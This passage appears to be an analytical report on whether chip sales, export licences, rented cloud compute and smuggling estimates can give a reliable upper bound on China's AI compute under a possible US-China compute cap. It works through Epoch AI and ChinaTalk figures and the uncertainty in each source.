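# Whether procurement intelligence can bound a rival state's total AI compute

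## What it means to bound another state's AI compute

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power ("compute") that a state may hold, place at one site or use to train a single artificial intelligence (AI) model. The most capable models need enormous amounts of compute, which governments can limit because it comes from physical machines that someone has to make, sell, ship and supply with electricity. If two rivals sign a cap, each has to judge whether the other is complying, and neither is likely to open every building to the other's inspectors. One way to judge from outside is to add up all the chips that the rival could have bought, smuggled or made, and check whether the total is below the limit. Information about these chips is called procurement intelligence. The main difficulty is estimating how far the true total might exceed the one that outsiders can calculate.

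In arms control, national technical means are a state's own ways of checking compliance, such as satellites and signals interception, which need no access granted by the other side. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, extend the term to customs data, financial records, energy monitoring and whistleblowers. They want a method to be reliable and to detect a breach before the violator gains much from it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include national intelligence among six possible layers of verification because states have long practised it and may be able to do it alone, but they consider its effectiveness unclear.

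As of early December 2026, no compute cap between the United States and China is in force. At their September summit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and to open a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report on that meeting, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions export controls and tariffs but no limit on compute. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, still treat verification between the two countries as a subject for research, testing and dialogue. Whether one state can bound the other's compute matters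 even before anyone drafts a treaty, because the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether the parties can verify it (Harack, Trager and colleagues 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*).

### Chips and the H100-equivalent

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. Operators network thousands of them into a cluster to work on one task. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about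 2.3 million H100e. An Ascend 910C equals a little over three quarters of one H100e.

Even this simple division can involve guesswork. Huawei has published no 8-bit rating for the 910C, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes that it is about twice the 16-bit rating. An analyst who knew the exact number of Huawei's chips would still be unsure of their total in H100e.

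The larger problem is that H100e counts a chip's peak operations, which can differ from its performance in use. When a model generates text, the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory, and a faster processor doesn't speed that up. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100e, but its memory delivers 4.8 terabytes per second against the H100's 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the investment firm Wing VC, puts the H200's output at up to 1.9 times the H100's on one widely used 70-billion-parameter model. A state under a cap written in H100e could nearly double its capacity for this kind of work by replacing its H100s with H200s, without using more of its allowance.

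Networking matters too, since chips in a cluster spend time waiting for one another. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposes an index that includes memory and communication between chips. In a companion analysis, Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Ratings can also overstate performance, because software can leave a chip well short of its rated speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* ranks Huawei ahead of Nvidia as a source of computing power in China, but warns that rated speed may not reflect real performance. For an upper bound, ratings that understate what the rival's chips can do are more dangerous than ratings that overstate it.

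### What the cap limits, and whose compute it is

A cap might limit a state's total stock of compute, the size of any one cluster, or the number of operations in any one training run. Wasil and colleagues address the last two, covering data centers above a permitted capacity and training runs above a threshold. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a milder arrangement, in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set size and allow it to be monitored. Daley describes this as a bargain to provide warning and considers it weaker than a cap on capability.

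A bound on total stock also bounds the other two quantities, but only loosely. No cluster can be larger than the whole stock, and no training run can use more operations than the stock could perform in the time available. For example, 100,000 H100e working at 40% of their peak for 90 days would carry out about 6 × 10^26 8-bit operations. But if an agreement forbids clusters above 100,000 H100e, a state that lawfully owns two million could breach it by wiring together chips it was entitled to have, and even a perfect record of its purchases would not reveal the breach. Procurement intelligence is therefore much better suited to a cap on total stock than to caps on cluster size or training runs.

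The negotiators would also have to settle whose compute counts. If a Chinese developer rents chips in a Malaysian data center owned by an American cloud company, that compute is Malaysian by territory, American by ownership and Chinese by use. The public data sets differ in which basis they use. Epoch AI's import figures, listed in *AI chips*, go by territory and put about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* goes by ownership and notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. The data explorer described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* goes by use. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates count only chips and servers physically moved into China, and leave out rented compute abroad. Anyone who tests a cap written on one basis against a figure compiled on another will get the wrong answer,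 even if the figure is accurate.

### The ledger

For a cap on the total stock within a state's territory, the accounting identity is:

stock = legal imports + smuggled imports + domestic output − failed and retired chips

Each term is measured in H100e and summed over the years whose chips still matter. If the cap covers the compute a state uses, the analyst also adds what its firms rent abroad. A complete version would also subtract chips that later leave the country. The sum doesn't need to go back very far because shipments have grown so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's stock even if no chip ever wore out.

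The identity holds by definition, so all the uncertainty is in its terms, which differ in who keeps the records. Foreign sellers and customs offices document legal imports. Smugglers falsify their paperwork or keep none. Domestic production and retirements happen in factories and data centers that the rival controls. Epoch AI does not subtract retirements because it considers them small relative to the growth in shipments. Leaving them out is safe for an upper bound, since it can only raise the total. A verifier who did subtract them would want proof that the chips were destroyed, because a state could write off working chips as scrap and move them elsewhere.

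ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the ledger method, trying to count every chip that China has obtained by any route. A companion article works backwards from the compute needed to train and serve China's models. This second approach is a useful check, but it largely misses chips that sit idle or run secret programs. Lists of known sites have the same problem. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using data on verified Chinese clusters, advise readers to treat the numbers as lower-bound estimates. An upper bound requires an argument about all the compute that could exist, because adding up what people have observed gives only a lower bound.

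### Why a good estimate can be a useless bound

A best estimate is a figure in the middle of the plausible range, usually the median, which the true total is equally likely to be above or below. When analysts give a 90% interval, they think there is a 5% chance that the true total is above that range and a 5% chance that it is below. An upper bound is a figure that the true total has only a small, stated chance of exceeding, such as the top of a 90% interval. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for chip sales run from about two thirds of the median to one and a half times it.

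Amazon's Trainium2 chips are a real example of bounding compute when nobody was trying to deceive. You et al. used satellite images and Amazon's own statements to place about 1.3 million of these chips in two large data centers, so the total had to be at least that. Their best estimate for the end of 2025 was 2.5 million, within a range of 2 to 3 million. The evidence against a much higher total, such as 4 million, was less direct. It consisted of how fast Amazon's rental revenue had grown when the sites opened, an analyst firm's judgment of who the main customer was, and Morgan Stanley's forecast, based on factory allocations, of 1.1 to 1.4 million chips for 2025. That forecast later looked too low, which weakened the case for the upper bound.

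Suppose a treaty caps a rival's stock at 1 million H100e. The rival holds 850,000, and outside analysts estimate 800,000, which is only 6% off. If their interval is as wide as Epoch AI's usually are, it runs from about 530,000 to 1.2 million, well above the cap. Assuming that errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the analysts have to allow an 18% chance that the rival is in breach. They could certify compliance with 95% confidence only if their best estimate were below about 670,000, and they could allege a breach with the same confidence only if it were above 1.5 million. They could do neither if their estimate fell between those figures, as it naturally would for a state that used its full allowance.

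The verifier can miss a breach or accuse a state that has complied. Unless its evidence improves, it can reduce one risk only by raising the other. Suppose it alleges a breach whenever its best estimate exceeds the cap. It will then falsely accuse a compliant state with 950,000 H100e about 42% of the time, and miss a violator with 1.1 million about 35% of the time. Raising the threshold for an accusation to 1.5 million cuts the false accusations to about 3%, but the verifier then misses the violator 90% of the time.

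These numbers also grow with the stock. If the cap were 10 million and the best estimate 8 million, the same percentage error would leave room for another 4 million H100e. A secret cluster of 100,000 would be too small to show up in such an estimate. A state could therefore be good at finding large hidden clusters but poor at estimating the total, or the reverse.

The invented example treats the analysts' errors as random, which is optimistic. A state that intends to cheat will look for the term in the ledger that outsiders measure worst and hide its extra chips there. An interval fitted to past trade may therefore be too narrow under a cap, because the rival had less reason to hide chips before the cap existed.

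### Two standards of proof

Most public estimates of China's compute grew out of the debate over US export controls, where a rough answer is often enough to judge whether the controls are keeping China behind and by about how much. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s as they tried to develop their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne. That kind of judgment can still hold if the chip count is off by 50%, but an error that large would often undermine a finding about whether a treaty partner has complied.

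Analysts also cannot decide by themselves how small the remaining doubt must be. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government would accept. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Daley expects a similar dispute over compute, in which opponents of an agreement could present any imaginable evasion as proof that it cannot be verified. An upper bound on a rival's chips is usable in such a dispute only if it comes with a probability that both governments have agreed to accept.

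### Why look at procurement at all

Procurement records are attractive because very few companies design and make AI chips. By Epoch AI's count, five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Several of them depend on one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC. Broadcom places Google's orders there, and Huawei relied on TSMC for processor dies until the United States tightened its controls, as You and colleagues note. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a stacked type that few firms can make. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, names SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the established makers of advanced memory, along with the Chinese firms CXMT and YMTC. Chipmakers in turn depend on toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines print the circuit patterns. According to Shilov (2026), in *'Remember his face'*, TSMC's leader,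 C.C. Wei, told customers that the company had no wafers to spare and blamed the heads of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials.

When factories run at full capacity, a rival's total is easier to bound because that capacity limits how many chips exist to divert. Most of these companies also keep audited books in countries where the United States or its allies can ask questions. But the advantage weakens as the rival builds its own supply chain. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture and the use of older chips as the obvious ways around customs data, and shell companies as the way around financial monitoring. China already has a chip designer in Huawei and memory makers in CXMT and YMTC, and a chip that Chinese firms design, make and install at home does not have to appear on a foreign invoice.

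## Sales records, licences and rented compute

To measure legal imports, analysts have to work out how many chips were sold and who the final owners are, because the sellers rarely publish either. Most sellers are public companies with audited accounts, which should make legal imports the easiest part of the total to measure, but those accounts are in dollars.

### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported quarterly data-center revenue and subtracts networking equipment, software and cloud services, which leaves computing hardware. It divides that revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. For the quarter ending in January 2025, for example, they reported $11 billion in sales of Blackwell, the company's new generation of chips. Epoch AI then divides each model's revenue by a range of plausible prices from press reports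 and analysts to get a range of chip counts, which it converts to H100e.

In spring 2025, Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion of H20s, a weakened chip it designed for China to stay within US export limits. At Epoch AI's price range for that year, $10,000 to $13,000 each, that would be between 350,000 and 460,000 chips. Each is worth about 0.15 H100e, so those sales added roughly 53,000 to 69,000 H100e to China's stock. The range comes entirely from the uncertainty in price, and if Nvidia gave an unreported discount, China got more chips than this calculation implies.

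Epoch AI's method can be checked against shipment figures that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, disclosed in late 2025. Through October, Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch AI's model had 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Those are good estimates for outsiders working from revenue. But ChinaTalk counts a Blackwell B200 as about 2.5 H100e, so the model's shortfall of 460,000 Blackwells comes to more than 1.1 million H100e, and the surplus Hoppers offset only 300,000 of that. Epoch AI is also more confident in its figures for Nvidia than in those for any other company.

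Epoch AI has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon. Until March 2026, its estimate was 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, with a range of 2 to 3 million. It then stopped inferring the number from data centers, used volumes that Amazon had disclosed, and cut the estimate to about 1.4 million. The new figure is well below the old range and close to a Morgan Stanley forecast that had seemed too low. It is also consistent with the satellite-based minimum of about 1.3 million. Because the old estimate was too high, the error would not invalidate an upper bound. But a range that was this much too high could presumably also be too low, which would make the bound unreliable.

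### From chips to owners

Revenue shows how many chips a company sold, but not where they ended up. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which is often a firm that assembles servers for somebody else. Epoch AI therefore combines several kinds of evidence to work out who owns the chips. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. Analysts have estimated each customer's share, and the customers' capital spending helps show whether those estimates are plausible. For China, Epoch AI can mostly rely on which chip was sold, because Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for that market. It also assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers.

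By this accounting, customers had acquired about 20.2 million H100e of the leading AI chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI traces about 15.7 million of these to named companies outside China, mainly the big US cloud providers, and about 1.1 million to Chinese customers. The Chinese total includes about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips bought through official channels, and Huawei made most of the rest. It excludes smuggled chips. Other or unknown owners hold the remaining 3.4 million. Many of these owners are probably neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, and some are national computing projects in countries such as France and Singapore.

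These figures imply a crude ceiling of 4.5 million H100e on the number of these chips that Chinese customers could have had, four times the recorded stock. The ceiling counts every chip without a known owner as having gone to China, and it holds only if the named companies have what Epoch AI assigns to them. It also depends on the 15.7 million being right and on Epoch AI's assumption that none of the chips Nvidia attributed to its largest customers were diverted or resold to mainland China. In the known smuggling cases, most chips seem to have passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies, so they would have come out of the 3.4 million without a known owner. The calculation excludes Nvidia's unsold inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

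In April 2026 it emerged that Epoch AI had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the unattributed category, so the same chips were counted under both Oracle and "Other". The correction removed around 1 million H100e, which is about 5% of the world total and nearly as much as China's whole recorded stock.

Epoch AI published the correction nine days after launching the explorer. The mistake hardly affects estimates of how much Chinese firms have officially bought, because China's own figure didn't depend on the faulty subtraction. But it would have raised a ceiling based on the unattributed chips from 4.5 million to about 5.5 million. Subtracting one company's chips twice would have had the opposite effect, lowering the ceiling by a million H100e even though nobody had hidden any chips. Epoch AI publishes its data and code, so outsiders can look for such mistakes. An intelligence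 agency's estimate would get less of that scrutiny.

Estimates are much more precise when an owner publishes figures for its own fleet. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, disclosed that it ended 2024 with 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power capacity, and it updated the capacity figure every quarter in 2025. Epoch AI used these disclosures to estimate that CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 811,000 to 866,000. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the chips in operation should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental rates. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. Analysts could make the same kind of estimate for a state that published similar figures, provided they were true.

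All these ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, and the market has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI, which last updated its sales database on November 24, 2026, estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. If the share of chips without a known owner stays at about a sixth, the number of such chips grows as fast as the world's stock, and an upper bound based on them gets looser every quarter.

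### What China has bought legally

ChinaTalk adds up China's legal purchases model by model, largely from Epoch AI's data. The main entries are:

| Chip | When China could buy it | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Until October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
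| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | About the same period as the H20 | 32,500 | 21,500 |

The total is a little over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. The top of that range is only about a quarter above the middle, and ChinaTalk is more confident in this estimate than in any of its others. Most of the uncertainty comes from the oldest chip, the A100, which Nvidia sold all over the world. Epoch AI estimates only that Chinese customers probably bought between 10% and 20% of them. Nvidia made the later models for China, so few could have gone anywhere else. Epoch AI does know of about $500 million in H20 sales to a customer outside China, but it counts them as Chinese, which is safe for an upper bound because it raises the total.

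The H20 makes up about three quarters of the chips but just under half of the total computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk describes it as arguably better than an H100 at running trained models, because Nvidia cut its processing speed much more than its memory. A cap written in H100e would have let China import six or seven H20s for every H100 it allowed.

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider export licences for the far more powerful H200, which counts as one H100e. Its rule limits exports to half the volume the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this allowed between 787,000 and 1 million chips, against Chinese orders of more than 2 million. Even the lower figure would have more than doubled China's total legal purchases until then.

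Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud* (King, 2026) puts the limit at 75,000 chips per buyer, while *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts it at 100,000. Across ten buyers, the difference is 250,000 H100e, though the licensing office must know the exact limit.

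The tighter limit came from Beijing, which wants Chinese firms to depend less on American technology. It licensed imports case by case, and according to James it required each firm to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Levi Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. By August 19 ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). At the end of August, Nvidia was still forecasting no data-center revenue from China (Stan 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*).

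Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, announced that those shipments had stopped and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At about $27,000 each, the price IFP reports, $2.4 billion would buy some 89,000 H200s. This fits reports that several big internet companies got about 10,000 each. So the United States was prepared to license perhaps a million chips, and about a tenth of them arrived. The licences therefore gave a usable upper limit on legal H200 imports but a very poor estimate of the actual number.

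About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved their import, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter. An analyst who relied on those sales would miss most of the stockpile, which amounts to more than half of China's recorded stock at the end of 2025 and could enter the mainland once Beijing approves it.

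### Chips that Chinese firms own or rent abroad

Chinese companies can also buy chips through subsidiaries in other countries. Until May 2025, US firms needed a licence for such sales under the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation from the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department then stopped enforcing the rule without making clear whether this requirement still applied. On May 31, 2026, it announced that companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever they operate, as Focus Malaysia's *US AI chip curbs cloud data centre boom, but Malaysia holds firm* explains.

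Nobody has published how many chips the subsidiaries bought in between. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from a Washington institute that wants stricter controls, cites a surge in orders from Southeast Asia. But the region's data centers have other customers, so the surge is only weak evidence of how much Chinese firms own there. The Commerce Department is letting firms keep running the chips they already have. Epoch AI probably counts these chips among the 3.4 million H100e with other or unknown owners, because a standard Nvidia chip sold in Malaysia looks the same whoever owns the buyer.

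Renting is simpler still, and US law generally allows it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s (about 37,500 H100e) at a Japanese cloud provider. ByteDance planned to use 36,000 B200s (about 90,000 H100e) that Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, would install in Malaysia. Reports of such deals can appear well before the hardware is installed. The chips planned for Malaysia were worth about $2.5 billion, but Aolani was operating only about $100 million of equipment when the plan became public, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026).

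King estimated that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100e in total. The lower figure comes from journalists' reports of particular deals. For the upper figure, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what the leading US AI developers use at cloud providers leaves 11 million, and sorting through Epoch AI's "Other" category reduces that to 9 million.

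The 9 million figure covers everything that anyone could rent, so China would reach it only if every other customer rented nothing. King thinks the true number is probably close to 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. The upper figure is therefore a logical ceiling, but it has no probability attached and is too high to settle any argument about compliance. The lower figure is also less certain than it looks, since some of the reported deals may still have been plans.

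ChinaTalk gets a narrower range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, with a median of about 1.03 million. It assigned ranges to the known overseas projects, the largest of which is a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and then applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The multiplier is a guess, and the top of the range depends on it. ChinaTalk calls remote access the most uncertain part of its estimate. The bottom of its range is below the figure King presents as a minimum.

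The missing information is in the cloud companies' billing records. As far as King knows, the providers share it with neither the public nor the US government. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. The Biden administration proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have made providers identify their foreign customers, but ChinaTalk was still calling for its adoption in 2026. Some providers may not know the answer. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and then rents them to its own customers. A neocloud's records therefore may not show who finally uses its machines.

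An analyst following shipments would see nothing unusual either. The chips go legally to a data center in Malaysia or Japan, and they stay there when a Chinese company starts using them. The user can also change from one month to the next without anyone moving a server.

### Territory, ownership or use

How much all this matters depends on what the cap covers. These are the chips that would count toward a Chinese limit on each basis:

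| Chips | Territory | Ownership | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s delivered to ByteDance on the mainland | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong | If the cap covers Hong Kong | If a Chinese firm owns them | No, while they sit idle |
| Chips bought by a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aolani's chips in Malaysia, rented to ByteDance | No | No | Yes |

Published estimates of China's share of world compute also depend on how it is measured. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts China's share of AI supercomputer performance at 15% by location. Epoch AI used customs and production data to estimate China's share of all AI compute since 2022 at about 10%, and the United States' share at 72%. It also estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5%. These estimates cover different dates and samples, so the gaps between them are not evidence of a hidden stock.

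Whether China would have been within a cap of 2 million H100e at the end of 2025 depends on what the cap covers and how much compute Chinese firms rent. If the cap covered chips located in China, the recorded stock of 1.1 million would have been far below it, leaving aside smuggled chips and assuming that Chinese firms keep most of the chips they own at home, as Epoch AI thinks likely. If it covered all chips owned by Chinese firms, the total would also include an unknown number bought by their overseas subsidiaries. If it covered all the compute Chinese firms use, the total would be between 1.8 million and 10.1 million using King's range for rented compute, or between 1.7 million and 2.9 million using ChinaTalk's.

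A cap that covers only compute on a state's own territory is easier to check, but the state could comply and still rent as much as it liked abroad. Washington could learn much more about rented compute without Beijing's cooperation, because many of the providers are American companies that it can require to report. For cloud companies based elsewhere, ChinaTalk suggests making Nvidia tell the government who is using the compute. Chinese officials trying to check an American total could not require Microsoft or Amazon to report.

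## Court cases, gray-market sellers and customs records on smuggled chips

Analysts have to estimate smuggled imports from the cases that come to light. The most detailed public estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e. Its 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a range wider than China's whole recorded stock of 1.1 million.

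Epoch AI calculated the total in two ways and combined the results. One calculation starts outside China with diversion, which means moving a chip from its declared buyer or destination to one that export rules forbid. The other starts inside China with the traders who sell restricted chips there. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then resold, so the two calculations should give about the same number.

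Both are Monte Carlo simulations. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a range the analysts chose, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of results shows how the ranges combine, but the simulation can't correct a wrong range.

### The alleged cases

Epoch AI collected twelve alleged diversion cases from indictments and press investigations. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Half of the H100e come from a single case involving employees of Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Another 111,000 H100e come from chips that seemed to be missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The other ten cases total less than 30,000 H100e, and the smallest involves six chips.

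Court records give the most exact figures for small quantities. In Florida, prosecutors told a court that one scheme had sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Those chips equal 126 H100e. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that servers worth about $2.5 billion went to a pass-through company. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 and that most of the servers the company ordered ended up there, but it gives no total. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, $510 million is about 29,000 H100e and $2.5 billion is 141,000. Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion reached China.

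The servers' power requirements lend some support to the higher figures. Grunewald (2026) notes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that a Bangkok firm, OBON, reportedly received the servers. Running them would take more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. OBON therefore probably wasn't using all of them itself, though this doesn't show where they went.

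Epoch AI then discounts the allegations, few of which a court has tested. It gives each case its own range, such as zero to 50,000 chips for Megaspeed. It also makes a general deduction for false or exaggerated reports, assuming that about 80% of what they allege is accurate, with a range of 61% to 94%. Finally, it divides what is left by a detection rate, the share of diverted chips that comes to light. The median rate is about 25%, which implies three undetected chips for every one known to investigators or reporters.

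The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. At a detection rate of 25%, this implies that the discounts cut the 282,000 alleged H100e to roughly 130,000.

### How much depends on the detection rate

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the detection rate is 10% to 80%. The calculation below gives the total at different rates, first using the discounted figure of 130,000 H100e and then assuming that every alleged chip reached China.

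| Detection rate | Total if 130,000 of the alleged H100e arrived | Total if all 282,000 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 520,000 | 1.1 million |
| 40% | 325,000 | 705,000 |
| 60% | 217,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 163,000 | 353,000 |

Within each column, the total changes by a factor of eight even though the evidence is the same. The total is also much more sensitive to changes at low detection rates. With 130,000 known H100e, lowering the rate from 80% to 79% adds about 2,000 to the total, while lowering it from 10% to 9% adds 144,000. An upper bound therefore depends on a judgment about how low the detection rate could be. Epoch AI's notes give the top of the range as 60% instead of 80%, but this mainly affects the lowest totals and hardly matters for an upper bound.

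Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled AI chips. Epoch AI drew on research into tax evasion, where the rate is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33%. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier transactions, including shipments that customs officers may have missed.

That reasoning is sensible, but chip smuggling differs from tax evasion in ways that could push the rate in either direction. Tax authorities can audit the people they suspect, whereas the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces the chip controls, had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia and reportedly can't freely investigate inside China. On the other hand, a large shipment of servers is hard to hide, since only a few manufacturers make them and they need a lot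 of electricity. The rate also has to apply to computing power, whereas a fraud rate might count cases. If investigators find big schemes more easily than small ones, they could know about most of the chips even if they miss most of the smugglers.

Two schemes account for most of the total. If the true figure is 530,000 H100e rather than the known 130,000, another 400,000 are undiscovered, equivalent to nearly three more schemes the size of the Supermicro case. If a scheme that large would soon attract attention, a higher detection rate is more plausible. But schemes can stay out of public view long after officials notice them. BIS stopped Supermicro's shipments to the pass-through company well before prosecutors published the indictment.

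Ownership data can rule out some of the worst combinations. Most smuggled chips probably come from the 3.4 million H100e without a known owner. The smuggled total of 2.8 million in the top row of the table would be more than four fifths of that group, leaving little for its lawful buyers. Epoch AI's upper figure of 1.6 million would be nearly half, which is high but harder to exclude.

Governments can be almost certain that smuggling is happening even if they detect few of the shipments. If smugglers send 100 shipments and each has an independent 5% chance of being detected, the chance that at least one is detected is 99.4%, but on average only five will be. One proven shipment would be enough to show a breach of a treaty that banned all imports, but to verify a cap on total stock, the verifier would also need to know about the roughly 95 shipments that went undetected.

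### Counting the sellers in China

The resale calculation multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI took most of its ranges from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist relied on a *Wall Street Journal* report that about 70 sellers were advertising restricted chips online in mid-2024, 25 of whom the reporters had verified. They assumed that the true number might be half or double the reported total, and used a range of 38 to 150.

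They assumed that the average seller sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The low end is close to the average they found in news reports, about 200 chips a year, so almost the whole range is above that average. They extended the range upwards because reporters had also found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Multiplying the low estimates for the number of sellers and sales per seller gives fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and multiplying the high estimates gives 1.8 million. The simulation's interval is narrower because both inputs are seldom extreme at once.

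The number of sellers is uncertain. Some advertisers may have nothing to sell or may run several shops, and the biggest traders may not advertise at all. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Among listings that gave a stock figure, the average was 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. They applied those averages to every listing, which gives about 98,000 chips, to reach an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s. They describe the data as patchy and probably unreliable, and treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

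Epoch AI widened the range for 2025 to between 20 and 200 sellers because reporters had published less about the market that year. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States had blocked sales of the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips reached China in those months, and that one seller handled almost $400 million. Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through traders whom reporters might find and scaled the total up to include the rest.

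This gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined this estimate with the diversion estimate by averaging random draws from the two distributions, giving diversion more weight. The blended median of 660,000 is above the midpoint of the two medians because the long upper tails of both distributions raise the average.

Averaging the two calculations also narrows the interval, because a very high draw from one is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw from the other. This is reasonable if the calculations have separate errors that tend to cancel, but less suitable for an upper bound if one may be right and the other wrong. Treating them as alternatives, with equal weight and roughly log-normal distributions, would raise the top of the interval from 1.6 million to about 2 million H100e.

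The two estimates also share some evidence. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale data, though these are small. The $1 billion of chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale in China could be a more important overlap, since many were in Supermicro servers and may be the ones the indictment covers. Epoch AI can't tell how many chips the two sources share. It averages the two estimates, so it doesn't count these chips twice, but the overlap makes the agreement between the estimates weaker evidence that either is right.

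### Three estimates from much the same evidence

| Estimate | What it covers | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
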